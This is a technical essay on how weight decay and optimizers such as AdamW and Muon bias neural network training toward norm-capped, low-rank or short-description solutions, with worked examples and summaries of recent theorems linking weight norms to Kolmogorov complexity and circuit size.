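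Wu and colleagues illustrate this with one training example, the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. The diagonal weights are in the ratio 2 to 1 in the L2 solution and equal in the spectral solution. With ε removed, five rounds of the standard formula give a ratio between 5/9 and 3/4, which matches neither. Over 500,000 updates with ε present, the ratio moved towards 2, and it did so sooner for larger ε. Training that stops while gradients are still far above ε would not show this shift. Gronich and Vardi leave ε out of Adam because it is negligible in practice but would dominate in the limit.

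Whether a small norm indicates simplicity depends on the norm. A billion weights of 0.01 have an L2 norm of about 316, but their max norm, the size of the largest weight, is 0.01 and would be the same for any number of such weights. Limiting the max norm therefore does not favor networks with fewer non-zero weights. It also does not limit capacity when width is unlimited, because Neyshabur and colleagues' argument about copied units still applies. Musat's theorem linking weight norm to Kolmogorov complexity concerns sums of powers of the weights, which grow with the number of non-zero weights, so it does not apply to the max norm.

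### Weight decay as a cap

With Adam or Muon, decoupled weight decay limits the norm rather than penalizing it. If we ignore Adam's constant ε and assume that its update moves a weight by at most η per step, then a weight must shrink whenever |w| exceeds 1/λ, because decay pulls it toward zero by ηλ|w|, which is then more than η.

Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove that if AdamW converges when it uses the whole training set at each step, it converges to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for

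minimise loss(w) subject to every |wᵢ| ≤ 1/λ.

The theorem requires settings for Adam's running averages that are usual in practice. Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, obtain the corresponding result for Muon with exact equalisation, where the limit of 1/λ applies to the largest singular value of each weight matrix. Loshchilov and Hutter got a weighted squared penalty instead because they assumed fixed divisors. Adam's real divisors shrink along with the gradients, so its updates need not fade as the loss approaches its minimum.

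For λ = 0.1 the cap is 10. In the three-weight example, (1, 1, 1) and (3, 0, 0) both have zero loss and lie below the cap, so both satisfy Xie and Li's conditions. AdamW would still end near (1, 1, 1), because all three weights receive the same gradient and therefore the same update, while weight decay shrinks the differences between them. The theorem limits where AdamW can stop, but the path of training can narrow the choice further.

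Without weight decay, nothing prevents the weight norm from growing. Lion, Hübler and colleagues (2026) find in *Muown* that the spectral norms of weight matrices drift upwards during Muon training without decoupled weight decay, mainly because the rows of the matrices get longer. An optimizer can therefore be biased towards one direction over another while the weights steadily grow.

### A case in which every norm goes to infinity

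Training does not always minimise a norm, even if the norm can be chosen to suit the network and optimizer. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) gives a counterexample. The task is to complete a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (x, 1) and (1, 0), where x is unknown. The usual matrix norms, including the L2 and spectral norms, are smallest at x = 0, and every norm goes to infinity as |x| does.

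If gradient descent trains the four entries directly, x stays at its starting value because the loss does not depend on it. Starting from zero therefore gives the minimum-norm solution. Razin and Cohen instead train two or more matrices whose product is the answer, which amounts to adding layers with no non-linear function between them. They use no weight decay, and they assume infinitely small steps and starting matrices that are balanced against each other.

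Their argument depends on the determinant of the product, which for a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc. Under this kind of training the determinant never changes sign. Every exact solution has determinant x·0 − 1·1 = −1. But if the determinant starts positive, as it does half the time with common random starting weights, ad stays greater than bc throughout training. As training fits the known entries, b and c approach 1 and d approaches 0, so a, the entry that stands for x, must grow roughly as fast as 1/d. With half the sum of squared errors as the loss, a loss of 0.0001 requires |x| to be above about 70.

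As the loss goes to zero, every norm of the product therefore goes to infinity. The norm of the trained weights does too, since a product cannot grow without limit unless its factors do. The matrix also approaches rank 1, where it acts along only one direction. Its two singular values are both 1 at x = 0, and about 10.1 and 0.1 at x = 10. Razin and Cohen's proof that training reaches zero loss covers only two layers and one particular kind of start, but their experiments with ordinary small steps show the same growth in deeper products. If the known 0 is replaced by a small non-zero number, the norm stays finite but can still end up far above its minimum.

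This refutes, for every norm, the general claim that gradient training without weight decay finds the interpolating solution with the smallest norm. It also counts against an earlier conjecture that training a product of matrices from small starting weights minimises the sum of the product's singular values. Razin and Cohen suggest that a tendency towards low rank may better describe which solution training finds.

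The counterexample is consistent with the margin theorems, which concern classification losses and allow the norm to grow without limit. It does not cover training with weight decay. An L2 penalty on the factors keeps x finite, and if the penalty is small, the penalised loss has its global minimum at or near x = 0, where the matrix is furthest from low rank. Gradient descent may not reach that minimum from every starting point, but the example shows that the built-in tendency of gradient descent and an explicit penalty on the same weights can favour opposite solutions.

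## Why does weight decay lead to low-rank weights?

A network's output often depends on a product of weight matrices. Weight decay shrinks the individual weights in these matrices, which pushes their product towards low rank. A low-rank matrix takes fewer numbers to write down.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions along which it acts. One can write any matrix as a sum

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

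where the uᵢ are unit vectors at right angles to each other, and so are the vᵢ. Each term measures how much of the input lies along vᵢ and outputs σᵢ times that amount along uᵢ. The numbers σᵢ, which are never negative, are the singular values, and the rank is the number of them that are not zero. The squares of the matrix's entries add up to Σσᵢ², the squared L2 norm. The nuclear norm is the plain sum, Σσᵢ.

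### A matrix with one missing entry

Suppose a model has to fill in x in the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, x). The answer is 4 if each entry is its row number times its column number, or 3 if each entry is its row number plus its column number minus 1.

The squared L2 norm is 9 + x², which is smallest at x = 0. For x up to 4 the nuclear norm is √((x − 1)² + 16), and above 4 it is 1 + x. It is smallest at x = 1, where the singular values are 3 and 1 and the sum is 4. At x = 4 the second row is twice the first, so the rank is 1. The singular values are then 5 and 0, and the nuclear norm is 5. (Razin and Cohen's matrix had no exact completion of rank 1.)

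If the four entries are themselves the weights, weight decay takes x to 0. The outcome is different if the weights are the factors of the matrix.

### Decay on two factors

Let W = UVᵀ, and let weight decay act on U and V. Then

Σσᵢ = Σ uᵢᵀWvᵢ = Σ (Uᵀuᵢ)·(Vᵀvᵢ) ≤ ½ Σ (‖Uᵀuᵢ‖² + ‖Vᵀvᵢ‖²) ≤ ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²).

The first inequality holds because 2a·b is never more than ‖a‖² + ‖b‖². The second holds because the uᵢ are orthogonal, so the projections of U onto them cannot have a larger total squared length than U, and the same is true of V and the vᵢ. Both are equalities when U has columns √σᵢuᵢ and V has columns √σᵢvᵢ. The smallest possible ‖U‖² + ‖V‖² is therefore twice the nuclear norm of W, which is the matrix version of the 2|c| found earlier for a single hidden unit.

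For x = 4, U and V can each be the single column (1, 2), with a combined squared norm of 10. For x = 1, the lowest possible combined squared norm is 8. A small penalty on two factors moves the preferred completion from x = 0 to x = 1, but not to the rank-one answer, x = 4.

The nuclear norm does lower the rank in many other problems, because it removes small singular values completely. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) works out a linear case with squared error and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. Training a product of two matrices with penalty strength λ reduces each singular value of the unpenalised solution by λ, and sets those below λ to zero. Training a single matrix instead divides every singular value by 1 + λ. If the unpenalised singular values are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 and λ is 0.5, training the product leaves 0.5, 0.3,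 0.1, 0 and 0, so the rank falls from 5 to 3, whereas training a single matrix keeps the rank at 5.

Kobayashi and colleagues also prove that for any differentiable loss, every local minimum of the penalised loss on the factors corresponds to a local minimum of the loss plus λ times the nuclear norm of the product, among matrices of the rank that the factors allow. The two penalties can agree before training converges. With infinitely small steps, the gap between them shrinks exponentially as long as the factors stay bounded, because decay removes any imbalance between U and V. For AdamW, they need simplifying assumptions to show that the stationary points match those of an L2 penalty, so the evidence for its low-rank bias depends more on experiments.

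### More layers favour lower rank

Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, give the general result for linear networks, which have no non-linear functions between layers. If L matrices multiply to W and the hidden layers are wide enough, then

smallest ‖W₁‖² + … + ‖W_L‖² = L × Σσᵢ^(2/L).

The layers produce a singular value σ with the smallest weight norm when each of the L layers contributes an equal factor, σ^(1/L). This adds σ^(2/L) to each layer's squared norm. As L grows, σ^(2/L) approaches 1 for every σ above zero, so the sum over all singular values, Σσᵢ^(2/L), approaches the rank. The table gives this sum for four completions of the matrix.

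| Number of layers | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 18 | 25 |
| 2 | 4.12 | 4.00 | 4.47 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 3.22 | 3.08 | 3.00 | 2.92 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 2.25 | 2.08 | 1.38 |
| Limit (the rank) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Adding a third layer changes the minimum-norm completion from x = 1 to x = 4, although the data and the decay rule are the same. This is the right answer if multiplication produced the data. If addition did, the right answer is 3, which is not the minimum-norm completion for any number of layers.

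The formula describes global minima, which training may not reach. With three or more layers, all-zero weights are a local minimum of the penalised loss, because near zero the product of the layers is too small to affect the fit. In experiments, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) finds that stronger decay produces lower rank, and that too much decay makes the norm collapse altogether.

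Depth can also lower the rank without an explicit penalty. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) find that deeper linear networks can recover a low-rank matrix from partial data without one. They find that a shallow model needs a nuclear-norm penalty to do this, and that ordinary weight decay does not work in its place.

### Networks with non-linear layers

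A ReLU between two matrices breaks the argument about products. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, use a different one that covers many architectures. For a fully connected layer, the gradient from one training example has rank at most 1, since it is the product of a column of error signals and a row of inputs. A batch of B examples therefore adds a matrix of rank at most B. With a penalty of λ‖w‖², the weights after n more steps are

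(1 − 2ηλ)ⁿ × (the old weights) + (a matrix of rank at most nB).

Decay makes the old weights fade, so what remains comes mostly from recent batches. Late in training, provided the layer's norm settles down, the matrix divided by its norm lies within ε of one whose rank is at most

B × log(2/ε)/(2ηλ).

The bound does not depend on the layer's width, but it is very loose. Galanti and colleagues trained a network 10,000 units wide with B = 6, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.008. For these values, the bound on the rank is about 7,100 even with ε = 0.3, which is already a large error. The bound is useless for language models, where one batch can hold a million tokens and each token can add 1 to the rank. Adam also divides every entry of the gradient by a different number, which can turn a low-rank gradient into a full-rank update.

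In experiments, rank changed in the directions the bound predicts. Galanti and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, for 500 passes through a set of small images and measured rank by counting the singular values larger than a thousandth of the largest. Smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger decay all lowered the average rank. Without decay, batch size made very little difference to rank. They saw similar patterns in a small vision Transformer. Networks trained with smaller batches had both lower rank and higher test accuracy, but batch size also affects other things, and Galanti and colleagues describe the effect of low rank on generalisation as marginal.

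*Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) compares four strengths of weight decay (0, 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001) in networks trained to predict a number. The layers' weights aligned with their features only at 0.001, and the paper takes this as evidence of a low-rank bias.

Without weight decay, a ReLU network can miss a low-rank solution even in a tiny problem. *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* (Timor, Vardi and Shamir, 2022) studies a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, trained on two examples. A first layer of rank 1 can always fit both examples, with the two units' weights pointing in opposite directions and each unit responding to one example. But if the inputs are more than 90 degrees apart and the targets point along different lines, gradient descent with infinitely small steps and small enough initial weights never converges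 to a zero-loss solution whose first layer has rank 1. In an experiment, 79 of 288 runs reached negligible loss, and none of those 79 had a first layer close to rank 1.

Timor and colleagues also prove a positive result for deep ReLU networks that have the smallest possible L2 norm. They use the stable rank, which is the squared L2 norm of a matrix divided by its squared spectral norm, or Σσᵢ²/σ₁². It equals 1 only for a matrix of rank 1. Suppose a network with k layers fits the data, and each layer has an L2 norm of at most B. In a minimum-norm network with k′ layers and a single non-negative output, the average ratio of spectral norm to L2 norm is then at least

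(1/B)^(k/k′).

For k = 3 and B = 3, this is 0.58 with six layers and 0.90 with thirty. A ratio of 0.90 in every layer would mean a stable rank of about 1.25. The proof extends the shallow network with layers that pass on a single number, each with a norm only slightly above 1. The signal must not shrink as it passes through the layers, so their spectral norms must average at least 1, which leaves little of the norm for other directions.

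But the result concerns an average over layers. The network constructed in the proof keeps the ranks of its original layers and lowers the average by adding trivial layers. A deep network could satisfy the theorem even if a few high-rank layers did all the nontrivial computation. For classification, Timor and colleagues prove a similar but weaker bound for the network with the largest margin, which training is not guaranteed to find.

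### Attention layers in language models

The nuclear-norm argument requires a product of two matrices with no non-linear function between them, and the attention layers of transformers contain such products. The product of a query matrix and a key matrix determines how much information a token takes from each of the other tokens, and the product of a value matrix and a projection matrix determines what information it takes.

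Kobayashi and colleagues trained language models with 125 million parameters on 10 billion tokens and varied the decay only in the attention layers. They measured pseudo-rank, the share of singular values, counted from the largest, needed to reach 95% of the sum of them all. Stronger decay lowered the pseudo-rank of both products, and the usual setting of 0.1 lowered it noticeably compared with no decay. Performance changed little. With decay of 0.1 in the other layers, perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) was 11.72 with no decay in attention, 11.67 at 0.1 and 11.70 at 0.25.

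They also examined Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained. In its attention layers, half the sum of the factors' squared norms almost equalled the nuclear norm of their product. Decay on these factors therefore acts as a nuclear-norm penalty. But the match shows only that the factors are balanced, and the product of balanced factors can have any rank.

Larger models trained more recently show much less rank reduction at the usual weight decay setting. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained OLMo-2 models with a billion parameters. With decay of 0.1, both attention products stayed close to full rank. Decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product but left the value-projection product nearly full rank. In Llama-2 models, the value-projection rank barely changed as decay rose to 1.0, then collapsed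 at stronger settings along with performance. Short training does not seem to explain the difference from Kobayashi and colleagues' results, because the fully trained OLMo-2 model of the same size is also nearly full rank. Weight decay does push toward low rank, as the theory predicts, but at ordinary settings the loss can outweigh that pressure.

In *Spectral Weight Decay*, Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) tested a direct nuclear-norm penalty, which subtracts ηλ from each singular value of a weight matrix. Ordinary decay multiplies every singular value by the same factor, so by itself it leaves the rank unchanged. In a language model with 257 million parameters, the penalty at a strength of 0.7 cut the average effective rank by a factor of 2.17 compared with no decay, and raised the validation loss by 1.1%. Allowing a 4% rise in loss, they could compress a model with 500 million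 parameters 1.89 times after training with the penalty, but only 1.14 times after ordinary decay. Ordinary decay had therefore achieved less than half of the available reduction in rank.

These studies use different measures of rank, which can give very different results for the same matrix. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 0.5 has an exact rank of 101 but a stable rank of 1.25. Its pseudo-rank is 94%, because it takes 95 of the 101 singular values to reach 95% of their sum. Its effective rank, which Andriianov and colleagues compute from the entropy of the singular values after dividing each by their sum, is about 73. They chose effective rank because cutting a trained matrix down to that number of directions preserved the model's quality, while cutting further quickly damaged it. A stable rank near 1 does not show that the other directions can be removed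 without harming the model.

### When low rank means a short description

At a fixed precision, a low-rank matrix has a shorter description. An m × n matrix of rank r is the product of an m × r and an r × n matrix, so it can be specified with r(m + n) numbers instead of mn. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of rank 64, that is about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. At 16 bits per number, the description shrinks from about 268 million bits to 8.4 million. Ledent and colleagues prove a matching result for linear classifiers. In the limit where their bound depends only on rank, the number of examples it requires grows with r(m + n), where m and n are the numbers of inputs and outputs.

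A low-rank matrix can still have a long description if its entries have many digits. For example, suppose we add a million random decimal digits to each 2 in the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), and set the last entry to the product of the two new numbers. The matrix still has rank 1, and if the digits start far enough after the decimal point, its nuclear norm is still almost exactly 5. But writing it down now takes about 6.6 million bits. A bound on rank therefore limits description length only if precision is also limited.

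A short description does not require low rank either. The 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix, which copies its input unchanged, can be described in a few words, but it has the highest possible rank and a nuclear norm of 1,000. A rank-one matrix of the same size built from two lists of 1,000 random 16-bit numbers takes about 32,000 bits to describe, yet scaling can make its nuclear norm as small as one likes. If a task can be solved either by copying every input or by computing one arbitrary combination of them, pressure towards low rank favours the arbitrary combination, even though copying has the shorter description.

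## When does a weight norm count bits?

The number of bits needed to store a weight depends on its precision and on the code. In the most common code, this number rises with the square of the weight, so an L2 penalty reduces part of a network's description length. For looped transformers with weights on a fixed grid, Musat's theorem gives a closer link, between the smallest weight norm a network needs to compute a function and the function's Kolmogorov complexity.

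### The Gaussian weight code

Suppose a sender wants to transmit a trained network to a receiver who already knows its architecture. They agree beforehand on a probability for each value a weight can take. An optimal code uses −log₂ p bits for a value of probability p, so a value with probability 1/8 takes three bits.

Let the sender round each weight to a multiple of δ, and let the agreed probabilities follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. If δ is much smaller than σ, the probability of a value w is roughly the height of the curve at w times δ:

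p(w) ≈ δ/(σ√(2π)) × e^(−w²/(2σ²)).

Taking −log₂ of both sides gives

bits(w) = log₂(σ√(2π)/δ) + w²/(2σ² ln 2).

With σ = 0.02 and δ = 0.001, a weight of zero takes about 5.65 bits, and a weight of 0.04 takes another 2.89, or about 8.5 in all. For a network with n weights the total is

n × log₂(σ√(2π)/δ) + ‖w‖²/(2σ² ln 2).

Only the second term contains the norm. The first grows with the number of weights and is usually much larger. A million weights with a typical size of 0.02 need about 5.65 million bits for the first term and 0.72 million for the second. Shrinking every weight to zero would shorten the message by only 11%, whereas using an architecture with half as many weights would halve it.

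The receiver also needs corrections wherever the network's predictions are wrong, and these take −log₂ P(D|w) bits, as in Grünwald's two-part code. Multiplying the whole message length by ln 2 turns the corrections into the log loss summed over the training examples, and the message becomes

summed log loss + ‖w‖²/(2σ²) + a constant.

This is the loss with an L2 penalty of strength λ = 1/σ². For σ = 0.02, λ is 2,500. Most software averages the loss over the N examples instead of summing it, which divides λ by N, so with a million examples λ would be 0.0025.

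Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, derived the same link for squared error. They saw the success of weight decay as support for choosing networks by description length, but called this version of the approach crude.

*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* asks whether a network whose weights are all 10 is more complex than one whose weights are all 1. With σ = 1, the Gaussian code needs about 71 more bits for each weight of 10 than for each weight of 1, although "all 10" is about as short a description as "all 1". Hinton and van Camp let the centre and width of the Gaussian adapt during training, which removes this difference. They also considered a mixture of several Gaussians. If most weights are near 0 and a few are near 1, a narrow Gaussian at each value lets the whole set be sent in few bits. This penalty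 pulls each weight towards a nearby cluster, so it no longer favours a small norm in general.

### Noisy weights

Hinton and van Camp called rounding every weight to the same δ a "terrible waste of bits", because a network's predictions may depend heavily on some weights and hardly at all on others. Instead of a single value for each weight, they trained a bell curve with its own mean μ and standard deviation s.

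Each weight now has two numbers, μ and s, but the sender transmits neither. Instead, the sender uses a string of random bits to pick a precise value from each weight's curve and transmits that value in the Gaussian code, which takes many bits when the rounding is very fine. The receiver uses the weights and the corrections to work out the right answers for the training examples, runs the same learning algorithm on them, and arrives at the same μ and s. The receiver can then recover the random bits from the curves and the values picked from them. Those bits could have carried some other message, so the sender subtracts them from the description length. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, credit this "bits-back" argument to Wallace, who introduced it in 1990.

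The fineness of the rounding raises the cost and the refund equally, so it cancels. The average net cost of a weight is

log₂(σ/s) + (s² + μ² − σ²)/(2σ² ln 2) bits.

The table gives this cost for σ = 0.02.

| Mean of the weight | Held to within 0.001 | Held to within 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.60 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.04 | 6.49 bits | 2.89 bits |

A weight that has to stay within about 0.001 of zero takes more bits than one that averages 0.04 and can vary by 0.02, even though the first weight adds less to the norm. A weight with no effect on the output can have μ = 0 and s = σ and then takes no bits, so unused weights no longer lengthen the message.

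Noise in the weights also makes the outputs less accurate, which lengthens the corrections. Training balances the length of the corrections against the length of the weights' description, so a weight becomes imprecise only if that does little harm to the predictions. Hinton and van Camp could calculate the average error exactly only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. Their measure, like the sharpness measures that predicted generalisation best in Jiang and colleagues' comparison, depends on how far the weights can move before the loss rises.

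### From squared weights to Kolmogorov complexity

Some researchers go further and treat the squared norm as an approximation to Kolmogorov complexity itself. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, start from a theorem about random strings. If one draws symbols independently from a known distribution, the expected Kolmogorov complexity per symbol approaches the distribution's entropy, the average of −log p. They treat a network's N weights as such draws, from a bell curve with σ = 1, and obtain

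K(f) ≈ (N/2) × E[W²] + constant,

where E[W²] is the mean squared weight and the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If this held in general, weight decay would minimise approximate Kolmogorov complexity directly.

But if the weights came from that bell curve, their mean square would always be about 1, and the estimate would not change during training. With the actual mean square, the formula gives the message length in a code designed for σ = 1. That length, plus a fixed amount for the decoder, is an upper limit on K(f), though K(f) may be far smaller. For example, if the mean square rises from 1 to 4, the formula adds 2.16 bits per weight, while a code refitted to σ = 2 adds only 1 bit. Trained weights are also not independent draws, so patterns among them can allow a much shorter description.

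The "constant" also includes a fixed number of bits for each of the N weights. Leaving this term out does no harm when following a single network through training, as Miller and colleagues mostly do, but it can reverse the order when comparing networks of different sizes. Weight decay lowers an upper bound on K(f), which does not by itself show that K(f) falls.

### A theorem for looped transformers

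Musat's 2026 preprint derives both upper and lower bounds for transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly. Each pass adds a position to the context, which gives the network unlimited memory. The network can output a symbol on any pass until a designated signal stops it. Such a network can compute anything a computer program can.

Every weight lies on a fixed grid, and the smallest non-zero weight has size δ. Write ‖θ‖ₚᵖ for the sum of the weights' p-th powers, so that p = 2 gives the squared L2 norm. Musat proves that, for every p of at least 1,

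smallest ‖θ‖ₚᵖ/δᵖ ~ K(f)/log₂ K(f),

where the minimum is over all such networks that compute f. The sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. For a function with K(f) = 10⁶ bits, log₂ K(f) is about 20, so the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights of size δ. Doubling K(f) raises this number by a factor of about 1.9.

To show that the norm cannot be much smaller, Musat turns the network into a program. Let S be the network's ‖θ‖ₚᵖ/δᵖ. Every non-zero weight adds at least 1 to S, so there are at most S of them. Neurons without incoming weights do nothing, and removing them leaves few enough neurons that about log₂ S bits can pick one out. One can then go through the weight matrices row by row and list the column of each non-zero weight, which takes about S log₂ S bits. The values add only a multiple of S, because one can write a weight of size mδ as m strokes.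 Together with a fixed program that simulates the network, this list is a program for f. The shortest program cannot be longer, so

K(f) ≤ S log₂ S + (a constant) × S.

For large K(f), this requires S to be at least about K(f)/log₂ K(f).

To show that a norm this small is enough, Musat stores the shortest program for f inside a weight matrix. An earlier version of the preprint used one weight per bit, positive for 1 and negative for 0, so it needed K(f) weights. The current version needs fewer because it stores the program in the positions of the non-zero weights. An 8 × 8 matrix with exactly four non-zero entries has 635,376 possible arrangements, so choosing one encodes about 19 bits, almost five per non-zero weight. In larger, sparser matrices, each non-zero weight encodes more. Musat chooses the dimensions so that, for very long programs, each one encodes nearly log₂ K(f) bits.

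The network must also read its own weights. It keeps two counters, one for the current row and one for the current column. The column counter's signal passes through the matrix, which gives every entry in that column. Each row has a unit that subtracts δ from its entry, and the row counter adds δ back for the current row only. Since every entry is 0 or δ, the ReLU outputs zero for all the other rows and passes on the current row's entry. For a matrix with b rows, the counters and readers need at most about 11b weights, which is few compared with the stored program when the program is long. A fixed set of additional weights decodes and runs the program.

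This also gives a generalisation guarantee that does not depend on the network's size. If a network fits all n training examples, its error on new examples is at most roughly its description length divided by n. For a description length of a million bits and ten million examples, the bound is about 10%.

The formula becomes accurate only for programs much longer than a million bits. For a million-bit program, the proof uses a matrix of about 2,500 × 2,500 with roughly 375,000 non-zero entries, more than seven times the 50,000 that the formula gives. At a billion bits, the matrix still has almost three times as many as the formula gives. A better-chosen matrix would need fewer weights, but the theorem does not give the number. The theorem also cannot rank two functions whose complexities are 1,000,000 and 1,000,100 bits, because a ratio that approaches 1 still allows differences much larger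 than 100 bits.

### Why the grid matters

Like rank, the norm limits description length only if precision is also limited. Otherwise, a single weight between 0 and 1 could encode a program of any length in its digits. Musat points out that restricting the weights to rational numbers does not help, because the numerator and denominator can be arbitrarily long.

The grid also means that every connection adds at least δᵖ to the norm. Neyshabur and colleagues' method of lowering the norm by copying units fails here because the copies' weights cannot shrink below δ. In Musat's construction, almost all of the norm comes from weights of size δ, so the norm amounts to a count of connections. A weight of zero adds nothing to this count, but it takes 5.65 bits to encode in the Gaussian code with σ = 0.02 and δ = 0.001.

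A weight norm can still count bits when a computation needs large numbers, because a deep or looped network can build them up from small ones. Multiplying a signal by 1,024 with one weight adds 1,048,576 to the squared norm, while multiplying it by 2 ten times in a row, with ten weights, adds only 40. Similarly, a deeper network can compute the same function as the made-up network with one weight of 1000, at a far smaller norm.

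Musat argues in the earlier version that ordinary computer formats, such as 16-bit numbers, meet the fixed-precision condition. They technically do, but their range is so wide that the norm of a trained network is a poor guide to its number of connections. Positive values in the standard 16-bit format run from about 0.00000006 to 65,504. In the squared norm, one weight of 0.02 counts as much as about 100 billion weights of the smallest size. Even if weights were restricted to multiples of 0.001, it would count as much as 400 of the smallest weights, although writing 20 instead of 1 takes only a few more bits. Weight decay alone also does not bring a trained network close to Musat's minimum, since multiplying a weight by slightly less than 1 at each step never makes it exactly zero.

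### From the smallest norm to trained networks

The theorem concerns the smallest norm of any network that computes f, and Musat does not analyse whether training finds such a network. No general method is guaranteed to find one, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable and a program that always found the smallest norm would approximate it more closely than any program can. In Shaw and colleagues' experiment on parity, a toy task, training failed to find a short solution.

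How strongly training penalises the norm matters too. Musat shows that minimising the loss plus λ‖θ‖ₚᵖ achieves nearly the best possible compression if λ is close to

δ⁻ᵖ × log₂(length of the shortest two-part description),

with the loss in bits. For a total of a million bits, each weight of size δ must then add about 20 bits to the penalised loss, roughly what it takes to specify the weight's position. A rough guess at the total length is good enough, since being wrong by a factor of two changes λ by only 5%.

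But for an L2 penalty written as (λ/2)‖θ‖² on a summed loss in nats, this λ is about 28 million with δ = 0.001, compared with 2,500 for the Gaussian code with σ = 0.02. The norm counts bits with either value, but in different codes, the first for sparse networks with tiny weights and the second for networks that use every weight. Anyone claiming that weight decay minimises description length should therefore specify the code and check that λ fits it.

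"Nearly the best possible" again refers to a ratio. If the best description takes a billion bits, one that is 1% longer is ten million bits longer. Shaw and colleagues prove that, for Transformers, minimizing certain other objectives compresses any dataset to within a fixed number of bits of the best possible, as model resources grow without limit. This guarantee is stronger, but plain weight norm is not one of these objectives. They use noisy weights and a mixture of bell curves, much as Hinton and van Camp had proposed.

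Musat's earlier version claimed that drawing weights at random from a bell curve matches Solomonoff's prior, which makes simple functions likely, up to a polynomial factor. The current version gives a partial result against this. Suppose we draw each weight independently and let the network grow without limit. If the expected number of non-zero weights also grows without limit, the probability of a small norm approaches zero. If it instead approaches a fixed number μ, almost no network ever writes a symbol or stops. To write a symbol, a network needs a neuron with both a non-zero incoming weight and a non-zero weight to the output, and a few connections scattered over a huge network will almost never meet at the same neuron. With d possible weights, the probability that the network ever writes a symbol or stops is at most about 2μ²/d, which is 1 in 50,000 for μ = 100 and d = a billion.

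Giving each function a prior weight that falls exponentially with its smallest norm does not work either. There are roughly 2ᴷ functions of complexity K, but the prior weight of each falls only exponentially in K/log₂ K, so the total is infinite. Musat leaves open whether random weights could produce a useful prior when the expected number of connections is infinite, and notes that earlier work on networks without loops found positive results. These results do not contradict the theorem about the minimum, because they concern random sampling, while training with weight decay looks for a single good setting of the weights.

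The proofs deserve independent checking, since the work is a preprint and Musat reports relying extensively on language models to construct them.

### Norm and circuit size

Unlimited loops matter for the result because a program's length has little to do with its running time. A program of a few hundred bits can run for a trillion steps, and a looped network with a small norm can do the same. An ordinary transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so the number of operations may be a more relevant measure of its complexity than program length.

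*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) relates a norm to the number of operations. Jacot studies residual networks (ResNets), in which each layer adds its output to its input, as transformer layers also do. He measures a function's complexity by the number of AND, OR and NOT gates in the smallest circuit that approximates it to within an error ε. If this number grows no faster than ε^(−γ), γ describes how hard the function is. Estimating an average by random sampling has γ = 2. Jacot calls the range above 2 "harder than Monte Carlo" and proves that, in this range, averages of functions with small circuits also have small circuits, up to a constant. He estimates that γ is about 18 for language models, based on how fast their test error falls with more data. At that γ, halving ε would take a circuit about 260,000 times larger.

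The norm he uses is not the L2 norm. In its simplest form it is

R = Σ |θᵢ| × (how strongly the output responds to a change in θᵢ).

A large weight adds nothing to R if the output does not depend on it. R also stays the same if a ReLU unit's incoming weights are multiplied by a positive constant and its outgoing weights are divided by the same constant.

Suppose we remove connections at random, favoring the ones with larger terms in R when choosing which to keep, and enlarge the remaining ones so that each weight keeps its average value. Then about R²/ε² connections are enough for an error of ε. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 connections, whether the original network had a million or a billion. A circuit can then compute the remaining network. This calculation ignores how errors from different connections combine, and Jacot's proof requires a more complicated version of R.

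In the other direction, Jacot shows how to turn a circuit into a ResNet with limited R. Converting a circuit to a ResNet and back can square the number of gates. If the smallest circuit has 1,000 gates, then minimising R guarantees a circuit of at most about a million gates, ignoring constants. Jacot suspects that the increase is much smaller for functions whose intermediate steps are also smooth, and he has a better guarantee for some compositions of smooth functions.

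R also depends on how abruptly a function changes. A step function that returns 0 below a threshold and 1 above it needs only a small circuit and a very short program. But R grows without limit as a ResNet approximates the step more closely, just as the steep spike had a much larger norm than the gentle tent. A function can be smooth without being easy to compute, or the reverse.

As in Musat's work, the guarantee applies to the minimum. Jacot hopes the result about averages will make it possible to prove that gradient descent reaches an approximate minimum, but no such proof exists yet. Neither result shows that ordinary weight decay finds the shortest program or the smallest circuit, and on some small tasks, minimising a norm leads to a different network than minimising description length.

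## When do the smallest-norm and the shortest network differ?

A network with a small norm can take many bits to write down if it spreads its computation over many connections or its weights have many digits. Some computations also need large weights, which can give a network a large norm even when its description is short. The bit counts for single weights below use the code from *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024), which writes each weight as a sign bit followed by the numerator and denominator of a fraction. A whole number with d binary digits takes 2d + 1 bits, so the weight 2/5 takes 1 + 5 + 7 = 13 bits.

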